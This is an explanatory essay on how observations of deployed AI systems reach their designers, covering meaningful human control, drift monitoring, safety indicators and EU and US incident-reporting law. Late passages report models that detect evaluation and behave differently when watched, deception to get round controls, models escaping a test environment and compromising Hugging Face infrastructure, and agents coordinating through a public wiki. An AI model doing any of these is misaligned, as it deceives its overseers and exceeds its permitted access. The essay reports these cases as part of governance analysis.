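# Feedback from AI Operation to Design, and Whether Human Control Over Time Depends on It

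## What the feedback loop is and what meaningful human control asks for

The people who design an AI system settle most of its behaviour before anyone uses it. They choose the training data, what the model should predict, the threshold at which it acts and the conditions in which others may use it, based on what they know and value at the time. The system may then run for years while its surroundings change. Feedback from operation to design is a feedback loop in which observations of the system in use reach people who can revise its design, and their revisions are then put into use.

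Meaningful human control is an idea from the debate on autonomous weapons. A system is under such control if it responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation and someone can rightly be held responsible for what it does. The idea is easiest to picture at a single moment, such as when a commander approves an attack or a doctor overrules a diagnosis, and harder to picture over years, because the people who understood the system at the start may have moved on and the conditions they had in mind may no longer hold.

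### The five steps and who takes them

Six kinds of people and organisations take part in the loop. The provider develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. An operator supervises the system while it runs and can intervene, and a user acts on its output. One person often does both. An affected person is anyone the system's output has an effect on, whether or not they chose to deal with the system. The regulator sets duties for the provider and the deployer and can enforce them.

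| Step | What happens | Who usually acts |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Someone notices, or software records, how the system behaves in use | Operators, users and affected people; deployer and provider through monitoring |
| Report | The observation goes to someone who has the job of dealing with it | Operators, users and affected people report to the deployer or provider; either may have to tell the regulator about serious harm |
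| Diagnose | People work out the cause | Provider, with the deployer's data and local knowledge |
| Revise | People with authority over the design decide whether to change it, and make the change | Provider; deployer for settings and working procedures |
| Release and check | The new version goes into use and someone checks its effect there | Provider and deployer, with operators; sometimes the regulator must approve first |

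The feedback loop is needed because different people operate and design the system. A nurse may see a failure on the day it happens but have no access to the model, while the engineers who have access may work for another company in another country.

A loop is closed when a signal leads to a decision, any revision is put into use, and someone checks its effect in operation. A team that investigates a complaint, finds the design sound and records why has also closed the loop, even though it changed nothing. A complaint form that nobody reads leaves the loop open, and so does a software patch whose effect nobody measures. The loop delay is the time from when a problem first occurs to when a working correction is in use. During that time, people can limit the harm with an interim measure, such as returning to the previous version, restricting use or shutting the system down.

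### Overriding, adapting and redesigning

A hospital might use an alert system for patients whose condition is getting worse. The software estimates each patient's risk from pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results, and pages a doctor when the risk passes a threshold. A company provides the system and the hospital deploys it. The charge nurse is its operator, the doctor who answers the page is a user, and the patient is the affected person.

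Suppose the nurse recognizes a false alarm and silences it. She has corrected one output, but the next patient with the same readings will set off the same alarm because the software hasn't changed. Her override is real control over that moment, but it becomes feedback to design only if someone collects and studies such overrides.

Now suppose the software adjusts its own parameters overnight from the day's data, including the silenced alarms. The next patient may get a different result, but no one has judged the change to be right. Nurses also silence alarms because they are busy, and an automatic adjustment would treat those alarms as false too.

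In a redesign, people look at the overrides, find out why the alarms were false, and decide to change the software or its use for all later patients. Retraining, which means updating a model's parameters with new data, can be part of a redesign or a substitute for one. The computation may be the same in both cases, but in a redesign someone with authority over the design examines the result and decides to release it.

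### From autonomous weapons to a general theory

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the weapons debate with *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British non-governmental organisation Article 36. The paper called for international law to require such control over individual attacks. To show what "meaningful" excludes, Article 36 (2015) said that a person who presses a button on a computer's instruction does not have meaningful control. Article 36 (2016) observed that others had taken up the phrase and were using it in different ways.

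Accounts of meaningful human control differ on what humans should control. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists individual attacks, a weapon's critical functions and whole weapon systems as possibilities. The choice matters for feedback because an attack may be over in minutes, before anyone could redesign the weapon, whereas a weapon system stays in service for years and its makers can learn from each use.

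A wider view of control also changes who exercises it. In Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, control consists of judgments by designers, commanders and operators at different stages of a weapon's life, and operators in some ways have the least control. They tire, they trust the machine too readily, and it may act faster than they can follow. If so, people must exercise much of their control over a weapon's behaviour during design, so designers need to know how the weapon behaves in the field.

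Diplomats have moved some way towards this view. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft by the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, avoids the word "meaningful" and calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" across the life cycle. Under the draft, states should prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. They should also review modifications that significantly affect how it selects and engages targets, and they must have internal procedures to investigate, report and act on incidents that may break the laws of war. These provisions cover several steps of the loop, but none expressly requires that an investigation's findings reach the weapon's designers.

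After the draft, the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Austria's delegate regretted the deletion of important paragraphs and last-minute changes by a few delegations, according to an automatic transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In November the conference extended the talks to 2028 without committing to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

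Liu and Xu (2025) found in *Human-controllable AI* that the phrase "meaningful human control" has spread beyond diplomacy to cars, medicine and AI in general, but still has no accepted definition. There is more agreement about its purpose. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes it as the kind of control that avoids responsibility gaps, situations in which no moral agent is responsible for what an artificial system does.

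### Tracking and tracing

Most of the later work in this section builds on *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of ordinary responsibility. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone acting from a phobia fails the first test, and someone acting after brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both tests to the machine together with the people and institutions around it, and they hold that each of the resulting conditions is necessary for meaningful human control.

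The tracking condition requires this larger system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Responding here means that the system would have behaved differently if the relevant facts or reasons had been different, a strict sense that the two philosophers took from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Their plainest example is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and labelled new pictures correctly. Most of the wolf photographs happened to have snow in the background, and the classifier's output depended on the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. It was tracking the wrong property, and the fault would have stayed hidden for as long as new pictures followed the same pattern.

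The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count. The relevant reasons may belong to designers, legislators or others along the chain, and the operator's need not always prevail. Tracking also does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have full control of it, and is culpable for that reason. How responsive a system must be depends on the setting. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would require a care robot to be more sensitive to signs of distress than a robot in a shop.

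The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The model for this is the drunk driver. He may be incapable of responsible action when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink, knowing that he would drive.

When a machine is complex, responsibility may trace back to someone other than its operator. A pilot, for example, should check, or have others check, that the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do. If he could not have found the fault, responsibility may pass back to the engineers or inspectors who failed in their own duties. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers have a duty to make such checks possible. They also insist that one person must have both kinds of understanding.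 If a weapon's programmers know its limits but regard its use as the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, none of them satisfies the condition.

Their account also uses "design" in a broader sense. If a self-driving car cannot deal safely with cyclists, better software might bring it under control, but so might separate lanes for cyclists. Design also covers training, licensing and the division of duties. A revision in the fourth step of the loop may therefore leave the model unchanged.

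### Four properties, and how they can lapse

Tracking and tracing are too abstract for an engineer to build from directly. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties that are more concrete. It treats each property as necessary and as a matter of degree, but all four together as insufficient. All four can weaken after a system is released.

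1. *An explicit moral domain.* The designers state the situations in which the system can operate and those in which it morally ought to, and the system stays within these limits. The written limits may stay the same while the situations behind them change. A limit such as "adult patients on general wards" can come to cover people whom nobody had in mind.

2. *Compatible representations.* The humans and the AI have matching pictures of the task, of the surroundings and of each other's limits. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues note that the relevant human reasons can change over time and from one context to another, so these pictures need updating. An update on one side alone can also break the match, for example when a new software version behaves in ways that the staff have not learned to expect.

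3. *Ability and authority that fit responsibility.* Following earlier work on human-machine systems, they require that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, nor their authority their ability: responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability. Ability can fall on both sides. The relation between a model's inputs and the correct answer may change, and people who seldom do a task themselves lose skill in it. The job description stays as it was, so the person keeps the responsibility after losing the means to act on it.

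4. *Links between the system's actions and human decisions.* People who take morally important decisions know at the time that they are responsible for the results, and others can later find the decisions behind any outcome. Good records preserve the second part for years. Awareness is more fragile, since leaving a system in operation is also a decision, and a manager who inherits the system may not notice that she is making it.

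The third property is the most exposed, because it can fail without any change to the software or to anyone's formal role.

### The hospital alert, once round the loop

Suppose the hospital alert worked well when it went into use. The clinical lead who approved it knew its limits and accepted responsibility for it. Later the hospital takes over a neighbouring clinic's older patients. Many of them take heart medicines that keep the pulse slow even when they are very ill, and the alert relies heavily on a rising pulse. It now fails to go off for some patients who need a doctor. This is called drift, meaning a change after deployment in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, that makes a model less accurate.

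A night nurse finds a patient in poor condition and notices that no alert came. This observation is easy to miss because a missing alert leaves nothing on the screen. She reports the missing alert to the hospital's safety team, which finds similar cases on the same ward and sends them to the provider with the patients' records.

The provider's engineers first suspect a faulty connection to the ward's monitors, but the connection works. The diagnosis becomes clear only when a hospital pharmacist explains how the medicines affect the pulse, so reaching it takes knowledge from both organisations.

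In the revision, the provider adds medication to the model's inputs and retrains the model with records from the new ward. In the meantime, the hospital orders extra bedside checks there. Someone must also decide how many more false alarms the doctors should accept in return for fewer missed patients. That decision depends on values as much as on engineering, and the hospital may decide differently from the provider.

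Finally, the new version goes into use, and the hospital and the provider check whether the alert now catches patients like those it had missed. They also check the other wards, where the change could have made the alert worse. If the alert still misses such patients, the diagnosis of the problem was wrong or incomplete, and the work returns to that step.

Now suppose there is no report. The code hasn't changed, but the alert no longer responds to the reason for having it, which is to bring a doctor to a patient who needs one. The clinical lead can still explain how it behaved with past patients, but her understanding of what it does now is wrong. Watchful nurses might catch the patients the alert misses, and because tracking applies to people as well as software, the system could still meet that condition for a while. Can a system that met both conditions at release still meet them years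 later if nothing learned in use reaches its designers?

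## Monitoring a system after release

The night nurse in the hospital example found the missing alert by chance. Monitoring is a deliberate search for such failures. People or software keep collecting data on how a system behaves in use and compare it with what the designers expected, so that they can find a problem before it harms anyone or prompts a complaint.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 studies of monitoring, including 36 blogs, white papers and similar sources. It found that tools for monitoring accuracy and drift were more mature than those for monitoring responsible use, such as whether a model treats groups of people fairly. This imbalance matters for meaningful human control because the tracking condition concerns moral reasons, which accuracy only partly reflects.

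### From a measurement to someone who can act

Someone first has to choose what to measure. For the hospital alert, the number of alerts per day is easiest to count, but it is a poor measure of whether doctors reach the patients who need them. The share of worsening patients for whom the system sent no alert is closer to the system's purpose but much harder to measure.

For every case, the software then logs the patient's readings, the risk estimate, the time, the software version and what the staff did. Without the version number, nobody can later tell whether a fault began with an update. The log also has to include patients for whom the software issued no alert.

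Monitoring also requires the correct answers, which engineers call labels or ground truth. For the alert, a label might record whether the patient got worse within a day. Some labels come from routine records, such as a transfer to intensive care, while others need a doctor to read the notes. A hospital that reviews only its alerts will learn how many were false but not how many patients the system missed, so it should also review a random sample of patients with no alert. Naveed and colleagues note that when labels are late or missing, monitoring teams use changes in the inputs and predictions as a proxy for accuracy.

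Monitoring results mean little without a baseline, usually the system's performance in tests before release or in its first months of use. A poorly chosen baseline can hide a problem. A hospital that compares each month only with the month before may miss a slow decline, and if it treats the first months as normal, any fault already present becomes part of the standard.

When the difference from the baseline passes a threshold, the software raises an alarm, which has to reach people who can act on it. In the hospital's case, these include a clinical lead who can order extra bedside checks the same day and an engineer at the provider who can look for the cause. Software can automate the comparison and the alarm, but someone still has to decide what to do.

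### Three kinds of drift

Probability notation can show exactly what has changed when a system drifts. X stands for the inputs, such as a patient's readings, and Y for the correct answer, here whether the patient gets worse. P₀ refers to the conditions the designers built the system for, and Pₜ to those at a later time t. The alert tries to estimate P(Y | X), the probability of an outcome given particular inputs.

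- *Data drift* is a change in the inputs: Pₜ(X) ≠ P₀(X).
- *Label drift* is a change in the outcome rates: Pₜ(Y) ≠ P₀(Y).
- *Concept drift* is a change in the relation between them: Pₜ(Y | X) ≠ P₀(Y | X).

Data drift can be harmless. If a hospital admits more older patients and the model handles them well, its accuracy may not suffer. Concept drift is more dangerous because the same readings come to mean something else, as when a new treatment makes a once alarming pattern much safer.

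The distribution of inputs, the relation between inputs and outcomes, and the overall rate of an outcome often change together. The overall rate is the sum of P(Y | X) × P(X) over all possible inputs, so it can change only if the input distribution, P(X), or the relation, P(Y | X), changes. This fits the observation by Naveed and colleagues that label drift, a change in the overall rate, rarely occurs in isolation.

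A patient's risk depends on how common the outcome is, as well as on the patient's readings. Suppose a certain pattern of readings appears in 60% of patients who get worse and 10% of those who do not. If 5% of all patients get worse, a patient with this pattern has a 24% risk of getting worse. In a bad flu season, when 10% get worse, the risk for the same pattern is 40%. A model that still estimates 24% will page doctors too rarely.

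When the hospital took over the neighbouring clinic's patients, slow pulses became more common and were no longer as good a sign that a patient was safe. A check on the model's inputs could have picked up the change in age and pulse within days without any labels, but labels would have been needed to confirm that the model was now missing patients.

### How long a rise in errors can stay hidden

Labels accumulate slowly, and a small rise in errors is hard to tell from bad luck. Suppose the alert has been wrong in 5% of cases and the error rate rises to 7%. The hospital wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing the rise. The number of labelled cases it needs is approximately

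n = [ (z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

In this formula, p₀ is the old error rate, 0.05, and p₁ is the new one, 0.07. The values z₁ = 1.645 and z₂ = 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The formula gives about 820 cases, which would contain about 41 errors at the old rate and about 57 at the new one. The hospital would raise the alarm at 52 or more errors.

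If doctors label ten cases a day, 820 cases take 82 days. If each label also arrives 30 days after the event, the hospital needs about 112 days to notice the rise. A system that assesses 200 patients a day would make about 450 extra errors in that time.

Hiring more people to label cases shortens the wait only up to a point, because each label arrives after a 30-day delay. With 100 labels a day, the wait falls to about 38 days. The size of the change matters more. The hospital needs about 150 cases to notice a rise to 10%, but about 3,100 to notice a rise to 6%, which would take eleven months at ten labels a day.

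An average can also hide where the errors are. If the clinic's patients make up a tenth of all cases and their error rate goes from 5% to 25%, the overall rate rises to just 7%. A hospital that tracked these patients separately would need only about 16 labelled cases from them. At one such label a day, it would notice after about 46 days instead of 112. It can't simply track every group this way, though, because with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each of 20 groups, it would get an average of one false alarm per round of tests.

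### The cumulative sum chart

The calculation above assumes a single test on a fixed batch of cases. People who monitor a system want to look at the results as they come in, and if they repeat such a test every day, the chance of a false alarm soon grows well beyond 5%. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this problem by keeping a running score:

S₀ = 0, and Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

After each labelled case, xₜ is 1 if the system was wrong and 0 if it was right. The allowance k lies between the acceptable and unacceptable error rates, so 0.06 suits this example. Each error adds 0.94 to the score and each correct answer subtracts 0.06. At a 5% error rate the score tends to fall, and at 7% it tends to rise. The score can't go below zero, so a long run of good results can't push it so low that it hides a later decline. The alarm goes off when the score reaches a limit, h.

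A standard approximation gives the following averages, counted in labelled cases:

| Limit h | Between false alarms, at 5% error | Until the alarm, after a rise to 7% | Until the alarm, after a rise to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,200 | 290 | 110 |
| 7 | 3,100 | 460 | 160 |
| 10 | 11,500 | 740 | 240 |

With h at 5 and ten labels a day, the hospital would investigate a false alarm about every four months and notice the rise to 7% after about 59 days, including the 30-day wait for labels. Raising h to 10 would reduce false alarms to about one every three years, but the hospital would take about 104 days to notice the rise.

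Statistics can describe this trade-off, but people have to decide which side to favour. A low limit takes up staff time with false alarms, and after enough of them people may stop taking alarms seriously. With a high limit, more patients go without a doctor before anyone looks into the cause. Whoever sets h should therefore be accountable for those patients, or at least consult someone who is.

### Linking an alarm to a claim about the design

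A rise in the error rate shows that something is wrong but not what caused it. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, uses safety performance indicators to link measurements more closely to the design.

These indicators build on the safety case. The standard defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment (as given in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2024). *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a tree. The claim that the system is safe is at the top, narrower claims support it, and evidence such as test results supports the narrowest claims. A safety performance indicator is a metric with a threshold, attached to one of these claims. If the metric crosses the threshold,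 the claim is false.

The provider of the hospital alert could use this method. Its safety case might include the claim that the pulse rises in nearly all patients who are getting worse. An indicator for that claim could be the share of patients on medicines that slow the pulse, with a threshold of 10%. If the clinic's patients pushed the share above 10%, the engineers would know to check the assumption about the pulse before the connection to the ward's monitors. But somebody has to think of the assumption beforehand. The engineers in the example learned about the medicines only from a pharmacist, so they probably wouldn't have written this indicator.

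This kind of indicator is called a leading indicator because it can give warning before anyone is harmed. A lagging indicator counts failures that have already happened, such as patients who reached intensive care without an alert, and can reveal problems that nobody foresaw. UL 4600 does not allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone. It also strongly recommends that they compare their leading indicators' predictions with the lagging results and recalibrate the leading indicators.

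When a threshold is crossed, Ratiu and colleagues recommend that the developer look for the root cause and respond in proportion to the added risk. For a fleet of self-driving cars, interim measures could range from lowering speeds to keeping the cars out of certain areas or taking the whole fleet off the road. The developer may also revise the software or its training data, and should correct the safety case.

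A claim can be false even though its indicator shows nothing unusual. A safety case may also contain too many claims for each to have an indicator, and a leading indicator may leave too little time to act. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose further indicators that monitor the indicators. One goes off when an accident happens without a warning from any indicator on the narrower claims, which means the set of indicators has a gap. They derived these ideas by analysing the argument behind the standard and did not test them on a fleet.

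Measurements can also change an estimate of risk without showing that a claim is true or false. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, connect safety indicators to the risk model behind a safety case. In their example, they use measurements of the safety performance of an autonomously taxiing aircraft to revise the original risk assessment.

Both approaches require designers to write down what they believed when they judged the system safe. This helps with the tracing condition. The clinical lead approved the alert based on assumptions about her patients, and she can learn from an indicator that one of them no longer holds.

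### What practitioners find difficult

These methods assume a well-organised provider with plenty of data. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) examines how far practice has come. The report, also known as NIST AI 800-4, is from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The center held three workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal staff, one for invited outside experts and a larger one with NIST's AI consortium. About 200 outside experts took part. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from 87 papers in the same way.

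The report divides monitoring into six categories. The right-hand column of the table applies them to the hospital alert.

| Category | What it asks | Possible measure for the hospital alert |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of worsening patients with no alert |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Hours per month when the alert is offline |
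| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, with outputs of high quality? | How often nurses silence alerts, and why |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Attempts to tamper with readings |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? | Gaps in the records that the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Effects on care across all hospitals that use it |

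Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature. Rao and colleagues say this could mean that researchers have studied human factors too little.

Participants described trouble at almost every step. They were often unsure what to measure, and they lacked good labelled data and established baselines. One called for thresholds that would trigger a review or correction. Others struggled to log systems that run across many machines, or wanted to know how to tell when a model has become stale. Developers often can't see how others use their models, and activity logs may contain personal data that a deployer can't legally share without consent.

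The most serious gap in the feedback loop comes after detection. One participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Another asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" An organisation that can't answer these questions may measure its system very well and still fail to feed what it finds back into the design.

Some causes are commercial. One participant said customers have no incentive to pay for monitoring as an extra feature, and several others mentioned its high cost. Companies also have little reason to publish what they find.

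Generative systems such as chatbots are harder still to monitor. They can respond differently to the same request, and there is often no reliable reference for checking a response. Rao and colleagues also note that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, and so may behave differently in tests and in use. This is a reason to monitor real use, but the papers they reviewed include warnings that a model could change its behaviour under monitoring too.

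The report records expert opinion and does not establish how common each difficulty is or which methods work best. Its evidence that response plans are missing is a few workshop remarks, though the participants included people who build, deploy and evaluate these systems.

### The duty to monitor under the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, is making post-market monitoring a legal duty for providers of high-risk AI systems. Under the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, providers collect and review experience from the use of their systems to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

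The amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires providers to collect, document and analyse relevant data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and it must let the provider evaluate whether the system still meets the act's requirements. Where relevant, the analysis must cover interaction with other AI systems. Monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and the duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by law-enforcement deployers. A separate article covers reports of serious incidents.

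The provider must base its monitoring on a written plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation. The original act empowered the European Commission to adopt a harmonised template for this plan. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July 2026, removed that power and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The stated aim is to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisation, but regulators may find the resulting plans harder to compare.

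Providers that already monitor their products under certain other EU laws, such as those on medical devices, may add the new elements to their existing systems if the protection is equivalent. IPN's *MDCG 2025-10*, a summary of EU guidance from December 2025, describes how data from use should continuously inform a device's design, manufacture and risk management. Article 72 is less explicit about design and focuses on whether the system still complies.

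Article 72 seems to start binding providers when the rules that classify systems as high-risk take effect, although the amending regulation does not expressly say so. The article concerns only high-risk systems, and those rules apply later than the act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. The exceptions to that date listed in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* do not include the chapter that contains Article 72.

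The law firm Cuatrecasas's summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, distinguishes stand-alone systems from those embedded in products already covered by EU safety law. The dates below are based on this interpretation and on the regulation's special rules for machinery and older systems.

| High-risk system | When the monitoring duty takes effect |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems (Annex III), for example in employment, education, migration or biometrics | 2 December 2027 |
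| Systems in regulated products (Annex I, Section A), for example medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems in machinery | Corresponding rules under machinery law, by 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change to their design |
| Older systems intended for use by public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even without such a change |

On this reading, no provider has to comply with Article 72 in practice yet, and the Commission's guidance is due only three months before the first group of providers has to.

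The exemption for older systems could work against the feedback loop. A private company's system on the market before the relevant date can stay outside Article 72 as long as its design remains essentially the same. If the provider learns from experience and redesigns it significantly, all the duties for high-risk systems apply, so some providers may put off a needed redesign. The exemption also leaves many of the oldest systems outside Article 72, and these have had the most time to drift.

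## Reporting incidents and near misses

Most monitoring data stays within the organisations that make and use a system, but a report of a particular incident goes to an outside authority, which can demand an explanation and a correction. Under the EU AI Act, a provider has to report a serious incident, one where an AI system has led to grave harm. It doesn't have to report a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, even if the near miss has the same cause as a serious incident.

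Legal duties to report AI incidents are new. Wei and Heim (2025) found in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted them for general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots. California and New York have since passed their own laws.

### From a death to the final report

For AI that is itself a medical device, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* limits the reporting duty to infringements of fundamental rights, and medical-device law covers deaths and injuries. Software that ranks emergency calls therefore illustrates the procedure better than the hospital alert does. Suppose an ambulance service uses such software after the rules for high-risk systems have taken effect. A woman having a heart attack describes nausea and back pain, the software ranks her call as not urgent, and she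 dies before the ambulance arrives.

Someone first has to connect her death with the software. The crew knows only that it arrived too late, and to see the low rank, someone has to look up the record of the call. Once the ambulance service has identified a serious incident, Article 26 of the act requires it to inform the provider immediately. The designers then learn that one version of their software gave one call a low rank.

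The provider then has to decide whether the event meets the threshold. The definition, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
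- serious harm to property or the environment.

According to DLA Piper, the act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and companies have complained about this. A death is the clearest case, but the provider still has to ask whether the low rank contributed to it, which means working out when an ambulance sent at the right priority would have arrived. This may be the first time the designers learn how many minutes a wrong rank delays an ambulance.

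The provider has at most two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other serious incidents. It must report a death as soon as it suspects that its system was a cause. The ten days run from the day the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. If nobody suspects the software for four months, those months add to the loop delay, but the provider probably hasn't missed the deadline.

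The first report goes to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale, and it may be incomplete. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) describe the European Commission's draft form in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The provider gives the software version, the dates when the incident began, ended and was detected, what went wrong, and the likely cause. The engineers therefore have to write down a first hypothesis, and they may discover that their logs lack the detail to support one. The report also bears on the tracing condition, because the managers who send it can no longer say that they didn't know what the system could do.

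The provider must next investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. This can conflict with an interim measure such as immediately ranking every call that mentions nausea higher, which protects tonight's callers but may destroy evidence. The provider should keep a copy of the old version and tell the authority before making the change, though Article 73 doesn't require it to wait for permission. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures, and it must immediately inform the Commission of the incident, whether or not it acts.

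During the investigation, the designers can find out why the software failed. For example, they might discover that few of the heart-attack patients in the training data had described their symptoms as nausea. The Commission's form leaves the definitive root cause to the final report, for which Article 73 sets no deadline. The article also does not require anyone to pass the lesson on to other providers, whose software may rank the same calls just as low.

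### Five sets of rules

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Death or other serious harm to which the system led | 2, 10 or 15 days | Formally 2 August 2026; in practice 2 December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU code of practice, for the most capable general-purpose models | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Voluntary code; the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duty since 2 August 2026 |
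| California's SB 53, for frontier models | A "critical safety incident", which may include deception by a model before any harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, for frontier models | The same definition as in California | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| US crash-reporting order, for automated driving and driver assistance | Certain crashes with the system in use shortly before | 5 days for serious crashes, monthly for some others | June 2021; these deadlines since June 2025 |

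Like the monitoring duty in Article 72, Article 73 probably binds no provider until the rules for high-risk systems take effect. The act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a consultation notice of 26 September that year, offered only a draft, with comments due by 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but at the end of May the Commission's page still carried the draft.

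Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with what the act calls systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice sets deadlines for this. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, says that a provider following the code sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The provider's reports must eventually include the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed. Designers need much the same information to find the fault, so the code supports feedback to design better than Article 73 does.

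Sidhu and colleagues found that New York replaced its own definition of a safety incident with California's. An earlier version of the RAISE Act had required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul announced in December 2025 that the agreed text gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. The start date is 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

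The crash-reporting order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes that involve, for example, a death or an airbag deployment if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Nobody has to decide first whether the software was to blame. Under Article 73, by contrast, the duty to report depends on a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one, and the provider, which has the most to lose, makes the first judgment.

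### What a harm threshold leaves out

If providers must report a mistake only when it causes harm, the duty to report depends partly on luck. If a neighbour had driven the woman to hospital in time, the software would have made the same mistake, but the provider would not have had to report it.

A rough calculation shows how long reporting only deaths can delay the first report. Suppose the software wrongly gives a low rank to five urgent calls a month, and 2% of these errors end in a death. Even if people report every death, the first report comes after an average of 50 errors, or ten months, and there is a 30% chance of no death in the first year. If people also reported one in ten of the errors that killed nobody, the first report would come after an average of about eight errors, in less than two months.

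The threshold also leaves out harms that are small in each case but large in total. Ranking a call slightly too low may cause only an hour of needless pain. Over thousands of calls, the same fault could make people who speak the local language badly always wait longer, though no single delay would count as serious harm to health. The fundamental-rights category might cover such a pattern, but a provider that looks at one call at a time won't see it.

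Other rules require some events to be reported before anyone is harmed. In California, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get round its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. Since 11 September 2026, EU cybersecurity law has required manufacturers of digital products to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. They must also inform affected users and submit a final report within 14 days of a corrective or mitigating measure becoming available.

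Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the code of practice for general-purpose models requires companies to reassess their safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. Companies must also report any pattern of near misses that seems connected with a serious incident, but they don't have to report a near miss on its own.

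Several incidents at OpenAI in 2026 have shown how unclear the threshold for reporting is. In July the company's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI disclosed this to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

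A second case involved a German wiki for software developers. Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* reports that thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used the wiki as a noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July, and that four outside researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents. Hennis doubts that the event met the legal definition, because nobody died and critical infrastructure kept running.

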